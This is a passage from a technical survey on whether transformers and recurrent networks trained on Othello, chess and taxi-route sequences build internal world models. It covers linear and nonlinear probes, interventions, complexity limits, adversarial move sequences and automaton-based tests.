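Suppose the activations contain m and t as separate coordinates. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + d, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2d, so 2d must be positive. The disc is white in the other two cases, and their outputs also add up to 2d, so 2d must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so Li and colleagues' probe may have succeeded by doing this multiplication itself.

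Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same design and found the same pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy after selected layers. The last column comes from Hazineh and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues.

| Layer | Linear, random network, colours | Linear, colours | Nonlinear, random network, colours | Nonlinear, colours | Linear, mine or yours |
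|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 74.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

Nanda and colleagues report a random baseline of only 34 to 37 per cent, which is too weak to be informative because answering "empty" every time gets about half the squares right. They also tried choosing the most common state of each square at each move, which was right 61.8 per cent of the time and is a fairer comparison.

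### Changing a disc inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board it represents, Li and colleagues changed one disc on that board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe returned the new board, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

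Nanda and colleagues got the same effect much more simply, by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. Average errors per position were as follows.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the right moves for these boards by storing games, so this result is stronger evidence than success on ordinary positions.

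More recent work suggests that the probe directions share a common structure. A linear probe for the board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square s a vector rₛ and each state c a vector f꜀, and scored each combination as

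rₛᵀ B f꜀,

where B is a matrix computed linearly from the activations. This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent as many parameters, and the original directions could be recovered from its weights. Interventions based on it left almost no errors, even with several discs changed at once. But Lee and colleagues searched for the best strength of each change separately for every test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach.

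The board does not seem to account for all of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and did so more often towards the end of the game. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Changing the network's representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use the board alongside other methods. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the board has a causal role but is probably not causally complete.

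### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Many squares are easy to classify without working out any flips. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and many discs still have their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a way to subtract this easy part from a probe's score.

The method needs a target T, the full input I, and some restricted information O that a researcher chooses in advance. The floor is the best possible score for predicting T from O alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score from I. For a numerical target, the score is the share of variance explained:

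floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The difference between the two is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that a network has computed something beyond O. If the probe's score is R, the share of the headroom it recovers is

U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted information alone allows, and a value of 1 means it recovers everything in the input. For Othello, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

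Garg estimated three floors on 1,000 random games, giving the predictor progressively more information. The first uses only the move number and the square's location. The second adds whether a player placed a disc there in the last four moves and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would be if no disc were ever flipped.

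| Information behind the floor | Floor accuracy | Linear, mine or yours | Nonlinear, colours | Linear, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and move number | 0.62 | 96% | 72% | 33% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 96% | 68% | 24% |
| Plus disc placement, no flips | 0.80 to 0.81 | 92% | 45% | −30% |

The last three columns give the share of the headroom, the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, that each probe recovered. The floor is the accuracy from assuming that no disc ever flips, which is 0.81. When discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", the linear probe's accuracy was about 0.99, so it recovered 92 per cent of the headroom. This is good evidence that the network computes the effects of most flips and represents them linearly. When discs were labelled black and white, the linear probe's accuracy was only 0.74, which is below the floor.

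A second test supports this reading. Garg trained one linear probe on the placement information alone and another on both that information and the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "yours" but made no difference for black and white.

The 45 per cent for the nonlinear probe probably understates what such a probe can do. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues did, and reached 0.89 compared with their 0.983. Putting 0.983 into the formula gives about 91 per cent, although the two studies used different test positions.

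The results also depend on the choice of floor. Garg's features describe a square's own history but not that of the squares around it. A predictor that predicted flips from nearby moves would set a higher floor, and less of the result would be attributed to the network.

### Other networks and other rules

The ability to predict legal moves is easy to reproduce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same data: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. With 2,000 games, the error rates ranged from 34 to 77 per cent, and models pretrained on text often did worse than models trained from scratch. Error rates were higher for producing two moves in a row, at 2.8 to 6.2 per cent even with the full data.

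Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the activations of different models. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching activations without paired examples, and regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes. But two networks could also have similar activations if they had learned the same shortcuts or only stored the same list of moves. Comparing networks can show that they have learned something in common, but we still need probes and interventions to show that what they share is the board.

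Changing the rules gives a sharper test, because the same moves then lead to different boards. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and variants of it. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another, it removes the trapped discs. Linear probes could read the board in each game. A probe trained on standard Othello could also be used to edit the network's representation of a variant's board, almost as well as a probe trained on that variant.

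They also trained the network on a mix of standard Othello and a copy with scrambled square names. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, about the level of chance. After one set was rotated to best match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had therefore learned nearly the same arrangement of squares and states under both sets of names.

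The training data also matter. The network that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games had a move error rate of 5.17 per cent, and its best nonlinear probe reached only 90.6 per cent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues found that a championship-trained network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board (recounted in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

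### One board update or many local rules

A person following a game would update a board after each move. A transformer that handled one move per layer would run out of layers, as with the shuffles. Nanda and colleagues point out that it would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight.

The network also can't easily use the method that other transformers learned for shuffles. Repeatedly combining 60 moves in pairs would take only six stages, which would fit in eight layers. But while any series of shuffles of five objects is equivalent to one of 120 permutations, the combined effect of several Othello moves depends on the starting board, so a summary of those moves would have to cover an enormous number of possible boards.

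A more promising approach uses the fact that a disc always has the colour of the player who last placed or flipped it. If each earlier position in the move list recorded which discs its move had flipped, attention could find the latest such move for every square. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can identify the discs flipped by the latest move, with an F1 score of up to 97 per cent. Removing this "flipped" direction for one disc changed the predicted moves largely as expected, cutting the average errors from 1.69 to 0.49. But each flip depends on the board before it, which depends on earlier flips, so the network has to start with estimates of them.

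Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in the LessWrong forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, propose that these guesses come from many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of the neurons behind this proposal. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is right when the disc on A4 has trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It can be wrong when A4 was legal because of another line, and the network must then correct the error elsewhere.

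Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by training a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced the activations of rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, but dropped sharply when they fixed the same neurons at their average values.

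They also switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central area, this cut the move's probability to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the test positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute to it.

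These results are weaker evidence against a world model than they may seem. The neurons in layer 5 mostly help to select legal moves using a board state that earlier layers have already represented. Othello's rule for legal moves is itself a list of local patterns, each an empty square followed in a straight line by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Counting every direction and every possible length gives 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares. A network with one neuron for each pattern would follow the rule exactly and would still need to represent the board.

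Local rules matter more in the earlier layers, which work out who owns each disc, but the evidence there is mixed. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) finds that attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, using the same mechanism across the whole board. Maar regards the results as mild evidence against the local-rules account. One reply to Lin and colleagues' post suggests that a large collection of rules, combined with attention that gathers information across moves, may be close to the best method available to this architecture.

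Either account is compatible with Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires the network to represent the board but not to compute it in a particular way. The network's errors would differ between the two accounts. Rules that are usually right should fail in unusual positions, and a rule about A4 to D4 does not apply elsewhere on the board. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. An exact replay of the moves would not become less accurate as the game goes on, but errors in working out the legal moves from the board could also cause the increase.

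Cao and colleagues also examined the network's activations after an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could separate the kinds of illegal move (those to occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those made out of turn). A detector that used no labels, only how far the activations shifted between moves, ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, modestly better than chance. The activations therefore carry some information about the rules of play as well as the current board, though these tests do not show that the network uses it.

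### What success after one layer implies

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller networks, including some with a single layer. After the first layer, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" had similar accuracy in networks with one, four and eight layers (90.8 per cent in the eight-layer network). One layer of attention and one MLP are therefore enough for a linear probe to read most of the board.

Part of this success requires very little computation. An occupied square never becomes empty again, so attention only has to collect the moves played so far to find which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first attention step, before the first MLP. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. Together, these steps give the board as it would be if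 no discs were flipped.

That board scores about 80 per cent with a linear predictor, while the one-layer result is 90.8 per cent. By Garg's formula, this recovers roughly half of the gap between the linear score and perfect accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise because the two studies used different positions. The layer also doesn't need to work out flips exactly to gain this accuracy, since it could guess from nearby moves.

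An accuracy of 90.8 per cent means that about six of the 64 squares are wrong on an average board, while 99.5 per cent means one wrong square in every three boards. The improvement from layer to layer suggests that this design needs several layers to resolve most of the flips, but doesn't prove it, because a single layer with a much wider MLP might do as well.

The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. But changing the represented board in the one-layer networks did not change the predicted moves to match. The architecture makes this almost inevitable, because after the only layer, the network computes each move's score as a weighted sum of the activations, apart from a rescaling step. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opponent's disc followed by one's own, and a weighted sum cannot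 check combinations. A network that derives its moves from a linearly represented board therefore needs at least one more MLP after the layer where the board appears.

This also explains why Hazineh and colleagues found that changes to the last layer of the eight-layer network had no useful effect, even though probes are most accurate there. Changes worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one attention head gave results similar to the full-sized one, so a network does not have to be large to have a board representation that affects its moves.

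### Why theorems about all lengths do not apply

A standard game has at most 60 moves, so the TC0 limit neither supports nor undermines any of these findings. This would hold even if tracking an Othello board proved much harder than tracking five objects.

The limit would be relevant only if the game were defined for every board size. On an n × n board that starts with four discs in the centre, a game has at most n² − 4 moves. The task would be to read a legal sequence of moves and give the final colour of a chosen square. Because the number of squares grows with n, the input would also need a way to name each square, such as a pair of coordinates.

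Choosing legal moves would still be easy once the board is known. The number of patterns that make a move legal grows roughly as n³, and a circuit can check them all at once with AND gates and combine the results with OR gates. This takes constant depth, so that part of the task is in AC0. Any serious difficulty would be in computing the board from the moves.

An ordinary program can replay the game in polynomial time by checking eight lines for each move, but there appears to be no published classification of this replay problem. If replaying is in TC0, the known bound does not rule out a fixed-depth transformer that tracks the board at every size. If it is as hard as every problem in NC1, no such transformer exists unless TC0 = NC1. If it is as hard as every problem in P, even a number of layers that grows as log n would probably be too few.

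*The Othello game on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete* (Iwata and Kasai, 1994) shows that deciding who wins from a given position is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These hardest problems are probably far beyond P. Deciding the winner is difficult because one must consider every reply to every move, which isn't necessary when working out the board from a list of moves already played.

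To prove that replaying is hard, someone would have to translate circuits into legal games, as Barrington translated them into products of permutations. Disc colours could serve as bits and captures as gates, but each move can flip discs in up to eight directions, so the construction would have to prevent unwanted flips.

In Chawla and colleagues' variant, trapped discs disappear and free their squares, so games can also last well beyond 60 moves on the ordinary board. The number of possible boards stays fixed, so if games can continue indefinitely, tracking the board is the same general kind of problem as tracking the shuffled objects. Chawla and colleagues cut off all games at 60 moves, and testing the same networks on longer games would show whether their way of tracking the board works beyond the lengths they trained on.

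## Chess: real games against random and adversarial play

Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a game on an ordinary board can go on forever if the players ignore the draw rules. Tracking the board is then the same general kind of problem as tracking shuffled objects. There is a proof of how hard tracking the board is for chess, but not for Othello.

The proof depends on the move notation. In source-target notation, c7c8 means that whatever piece is on c7 moves to c8. Standard notation names the piece, as in Qc8 for a queen that moves to c8.

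### Five chess pieces as five shuffled objects

Merrill and colleagues translate lists of swaps into lists of chess moves. In their starting position, the five objects to be swapped are Black's rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black also has a king on h1, and White has a king on a1 and pawns on a2 and b2.

To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves:

| Black's move | Piece from a8 is on | Piece from c8 is on |
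|---|---|---|
| a8a7 | a7 | c8 |
| c8c6 | a7 | c6 |
| a7c7 | c7 | c6 |
| c6a6 | c7 | a6 |
| c7c8 | c8 | a6 |
| a6a8 | c8 | a8 |

After each of these moves, White moves the king between a1 and b1, so the king ends where it began. The pawns shield it from the rook and queens. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the same twelve moves are legal whichever pieces stand on a8 and c8. Other pairs of pieces can swap places in a similar way.

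After the last move in the list, the rook is on a8 if and only if the first object is back in its original position. Deciding whether the first object is back there is NC1-complete for five shuffled objects, so tracking a chessboard is at least as hard. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can track the board for every list of moves.

Standard notation would make this question easy, because the latest move to a8 would begin with R or Q, so one lookup would show whether the rook is there. Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make tracking easier.

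The proof uses an ordinary board but idealises other parts of the game. The starting position is unusual, although a normal game could reach it. The game can have any length, and draws don't count. Tournament rules end a game once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, which leaves room for only twelve swaps. The formal task also includes lists with illegal moves, where the correct output is a special "null" state, but the translated swaps never contain illegal moves.

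As with Othello, the theorem does not rule out a transformer that tracks every game of realistic length. Chess suits the method of combining pairs better than Othello does, because one can summarise a stretch of source-target moves without knowing the pieces. The summary records, for each of the 64 squares, which square its present occupant came from, or that the square is now empty. Two consecutive summaries combine into a third, so seven stages cover 128 moves. Castling and en passant captures need extra work because they also change squares that the notation doesn't mention.

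### Predicting the whole state after every move

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, measured how accurately trained networks track games of realistic length. They used about 10 million human games from the website Lichess, in source-target notation. After every move, the network had to output 75 labels. Sixty-four gave the contents of the squares, and the other eleven covered whose turn it was, castling rights, en passant captures and two move counters. A state counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right.

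Walker and Lyons used three test sets of 10,000 games each. The first contained new human games, which averaged 69 moves (counting each player's turn as one move). The second contained games in which both sides chose uniformly among the legal moves, and these averaged 328 moves. The third contained the random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain errors on those games.

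The comparison covers a transformer and three recurrent designs: Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, Mamba-3, and SLiCE, which updates its state with a matrix made of small blocks. In theory, recurrent layers with expressive enough updates can exceed the TC0 limit. The table gives the percentage of states that the transformer got entirely right, with the range for the recurrent designs in brackets.

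| Layers | Transformer's parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 million | 26.69 (41.23–51.97) | 12.38 (19.44–26.47) | 2.63 (4.14–5.66) |
| 2 | 7.8 million | 74.44 (96.57–99.12) | 39.10 (74.65–88.43) | 8.58 (33.16–36.15) |
| 4 | 18.1 million | 99.86 (99.85–99.94) | 92.51 (94.40–98.06) | 59.45 (56.88–70.85) |
| 6 | 36.7 million | 99.96 (99.95–99.99) | 97.38 (96.60–99.03) | 72.93 (61.19–81.13) |

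With four layers, all four designs look equally good on human games, scoring between 99.85 and 99.94 per cent. On random games of the same lengths, their scores range from 92.51 to 98.06 per cent.

Even the largest transformer rarely tracks a long random game from start to finish. It got every state right in 99.6 per cent of the human games and 76.6 per cent of the shortened random games, but in only 4.9 per cent of the full-length random games. In the full-length games, its accuracy on whole states was almost perfect for the first 20 moves, about 80 per cent around move 170, and close to zero after move 400. About 96 per cent of the individual labels were still right by then.

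### Why the ranking changes

With six layers, Gated DeltaNet comes second on the shortened random games and last on the full-length ones. The move counters explain much of this drop. It got both counters right in 66 per cent of states there, compared with 85 to 87 per cent for the other designs. The ranking changes if only the 64 squares count. Gated DeltaNet then comes second again with 87.4 per cent, behind Mamba-3 with 92.1, and the transformer comes last with 81.2.

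Some comparisons are also between models of different sizes. At six layers, the main designs range from 35 million parameters (Gated DeltaNet) to 43 million (Mamba-3). Walker and Lyons trained each final configuration with one random seed, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test games, so another training run could reverse some of the smaller differences.

They also tested a less expressive version of each recurrent design. On the shortened random games, SLiCE with blocks beat a version with a diagonal matrix by 5 to 22 percentage points, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13. The diagonal version of SLiCE has fewer parameters at each size, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the four-layer version with blocks (18.6 million parameters) scored 94.4 per cent and the six-layer diagonal version (27.2 million) scored 91.3.

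Gated DeltaNet gives the cleanest comparison because it has the same number of parameters with or without negative eigenvalues. Allowing them improved its results by 1.2 points with one layer, 8.1 with two and 2.0 with four, but made almost no difference with six.

### Steering a model into an illegal move

A network that predicts moves can score well on average and still fail in positions that its test games rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, searched for such positions. They call a model sound if its preferred next move is legal after every legal game, so a single illegal prediction after a legal game shows that the model is unsound.

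The experiments used 24 transformers with the GPT-2 design, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Each was trained on random games, human games or games played by chess engines, none longer than 150 moves. Some models learned ordinary next-token prediction, and others learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal options. Half of the models of each kind were trained jointly with a linear board probe.

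For each model, Balogh and Jelasity took 1,000 openings of ten moves from its training data. An adversary then played White and the model played Black. The strongest adversary looks one move ahead. If s is the game so far, it chooses the legal move a that maximises

max P(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the reply. A simpler adversary chose legal moves at random. The table shows results for the models trained on ordinary next-token prediction without a joint probe. The last two columns give the percentage of games in which the adversary succeeded.

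| Training games | Legal predictions on unseen games | Random adversary | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 10.7% | about 38% |

None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one adversary succeeded almost every time. The model trained on 10 million random games predicted a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time on unseen games, but the strongest adversary succeeded against it in 97 per cent of games, after about 50 moves on average.

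The model trained on human games looks much safer, but its advantage shrinks in unfamiliar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 20, 40 or 60 random moves instead of a human opening, the strongest adversary's success rate rose from about 38 per cent to 67, 79 and 86 per cent. They suspect that the model seemed sound because it tends to play strong moves, which keep the game close to positions like those in its training data. It also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because its games against the random adversary lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games. Its games were probably shorter because good play soon checkmates a random opponent.

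The failure rates are hard to interpret as errors about the board, partly because the adversary also succeeds when the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. These predictions account for about half of the strongest adversary's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games. They break the rules, but the model might still represent the position of every piece correctly.

Many of the models that learned to spread their probability over all legal moves also became unreliable abruptly after move 150, the length of the longest training game. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models do not use an abstract board that is independent of length. But GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for later positions were never trained. The failure could therefore come from the position encoding, even if the model represents the board well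 at ordinary lengths.

### What the board probes added

Earlier chess research reached more optimistic conclusions. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Toshniwal and colleagues (2022) and Karvonen (2024) trained language models on chess games, examined their predictions, probed their activations, and argued that the models had world models consistent with the real board.

Balogh and Jelasity's own probes were also accurate. Linear probes trained after the model was finished classified 82 to 97 per cent of squares correctly. Empty squares inflate this score, and on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one, accuracy was 56 to 93 per cent. When they trained the probe jointly with the model on one of the larger datasets (8 million games or more), it classified almost every square correctly.

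Encoding the board almost perfectly hardly made the models more reliable. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest adversary succeeded in 97.6 per cent of games with joint training and 97.2 per cent without it. A model can therefore fail to predict legal moves even when a linear probe can read the board from its activations.

Another adversary chose the moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. This increased the probe's errors, but the adversary defeated the same model in only 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for the random adversary. Only 14 per cent of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the probe's board.

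Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they extract has no causal role in most of the models, but they probed only the last layer, so their evidence supports this conclusion only for that layer. A chess model that uses a board to choose legal moves must do so in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT does. Balogh and Jelasity also found that small changes to the last layer that would improve the probe are almost unrelated to those that would improve the next-token prediction, but this could be true even if the model had used its board earlier. Intervening in the middle layers could test whether it had.

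### The depth limit or shortcuts from human games

The transformer's failures might come from the TC0 limit or from shortcuts that work well on human games. Walker and Lyons's results for small networks seem to support the first explanation. With one or two layers, the transformer does far worse than the recurrent designs, and richer recurrent updates usually help on random games.

But Mamba-2's diagonal updates keep it within TC0, like a transformer. With two layers, it scored 68 per cent on the shortened random games, compared with the transformer's 39, and a limit that applies to both can't explain this gap. The six-layer transformer also beat SLiCE on these games, although SLiCE's updates are more expressive.

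The expressivity limit doesn't explain the drop in accuracy from human to random games of the same lengths well either. The recurrent designs also lost accuracy, and on the full-length games none of the four designs got any state completely right between moves 500 and 520. A recurrent network with suitable weights could track the board at any of these lengths, so the recurrent designs' failures must come from what they learned. The same may be true of the transformer, though random games could also require more computation than human games of equal length.

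Shortcuts better explain the contrast between human and random games, as long as they include more than memorised positions. About 23 per cent of the positions in the human test games also occur in the training games, but the six-layer transformer was 99.95 per cent accurate on the rest. Any shortcuts it uses must therefore rely on broader regularities, such as where pieces usually stand.

Training on human games can't be the only source of the problem, because the models trained on random games were even easier to defeat. Random games are also a poor guide to positions that an adversary chooses for their difficulty. Balogh and Jelasity found that larger training sets made models more robust, whatever kind of games the sets contained. Since the architecture stayed the same, this suggests that the problem is one of learnability.

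Improvement with scale fits both explanations. If the limit causes the failures, a deeper network should track longer games before it fails. If shortcuts cause them, a larger network may learn better shortcuts or replace them with the actual rules. The transformer's accuracy on full-length random games rose from 59 to 73 per cent when Walker and Lyons went from four to six layers, but they also increased the width, so it isn't clear which change helped.

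A better test would separate the effects of depth, length and training data. Researchers could train the same transformer on random games to see whether the gap between human and random games closes at a fixed depth. They could also train transformers of different depths on games built from Merrill and colleagues' twelve-move swaps. If the required depth kept growing with the number of swaps, as it did for shuffled objects, shortcuts from human play could not explain that growth.

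## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good prediction without the right states

One of the chess models almost always predicted legal moves on unseen games, yet an adversary could nearly always make it fail. A 1950s theorem about finite automata helps explain how this can happen. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the theorem into two tests that need only a network's outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead define a world model by a network's internal states.

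### States defined by what can follow

The tests treat the world as a finite automaton, like the shuffled objects, with a fixed starting state and a dead end for illegal actions. The automaton's language, L, is the set of all legal sequences. Two histories s and t are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

sx ∈ L ⟺ tx ∈ L.

Two histories belong to the same class exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise L exactly when there are finitely many of these classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, so two histories lead to the same state exactly when they belong to the same class.

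Suppose a taxi starts at the south-west corner of a four-by-four grid of intersections. All the streets are two-way, and the taxi logs each move as N, E, S or W.

| History | Column, row | Legal next moves | Is EE legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN | 2, 2 | all four | yes |
| NE | 2, 2 | all four | yes |
| EEN | 3, 2 | all four | no |

EN and NE lead to the same state. EEN leads to a different one, but showing this takes two further moves. Grouping the 16 intersections by their legal next moves gives only nine groups. Splitting each group by where its moves lead then separates all 16, much as the colouring test for graphs splits vertices by their neighbours' colours.

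A network has the right language if it gives exactly the right set of legal moves after every history, but one that is nearly always right may still be far from having the right language. For example, Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of board states, although it stores nothing about the board.

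### Compression and distinction

Trained networks give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than 1 per cent.

The compression test uses two different histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass. For example, a network that accepts EE after EN but not after NE would fail on that pair.

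The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but become illegal after the second only at their last move. Let B′ be the corresponding set according to the network. Then

recall = the share of B that the network accepts after the first history but not the second

precision = the share of B′ that is really legal after the first history but not the second.

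For EN and EEN, B contains EE and longer continuations such as NEE. A network that accepts EE after both histories loses recall. Since B and B′ can be enormous, Vafa and colleagues estimated B from continuations of up to five moves and B′ from 30 samples.

### A transformer's map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions. One dataset contained the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another contained shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third contained random walks. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

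The network for shortest routes had 12 layers and 89 million parameters. The other two had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Legal next move | Linear probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
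|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores in the first two rows may come partly from the data. A shortest route never uses a street if there is a shorter way between its two ends, so the first network's training data included no such streets. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would also give almost no probability to legal moves away from the destination. Neither point explains the third row, where the network distinguished nearly all states but failed the compression test half the time.

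That score of 0.50 depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller set of tests on the same network, compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01 per cent, where distinction recall was still 0.97. Under the standard threshold, a move with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a disagreement. The test is also strict because a pair passes only if the network accepts every move in all 30 continuations, which would be 1,500 moves if the continuations averaged 50 each. If errors were independent, rejecting one move in about 2,200 would fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next move, the network scored 100 per cent.

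Detours are a better test of the practical effect. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1 per cent of moves cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. For the network trained on random walks, the share was still 97 per cent when they replaced half the moves, and 74 per cent when they replaced three quarters. This second network's compression failures therefore did little harm until detours were very frequent.

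Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from 6,400 of this network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets and added a false one only when a move was illegal. The resulting map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they mislabelled random moves in valid routes until the same share contained an error as in the network's routes. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just isolated mistakes. But a network with a correct map could produce similar errors if it tracked its position incorrectly, because it would then give directions for a different intersection.

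### Othello and seating puzzles

The two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained score very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, which agrees with the evidence from probes that it represents the board. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of each network's moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games.

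They also gave eight language models, all now outdated, puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. When two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, GPT-4 often judged a new statement differently depending on which set it followed. The best compression score was 0.53, from a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters.

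### Fitting a network to many small tasks

A network that predicts well on one task may not use the same knowledge on another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and colleagues, introduced the inductive-bias probe to test this. The probe measures how a trained network generalises from a little new data, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

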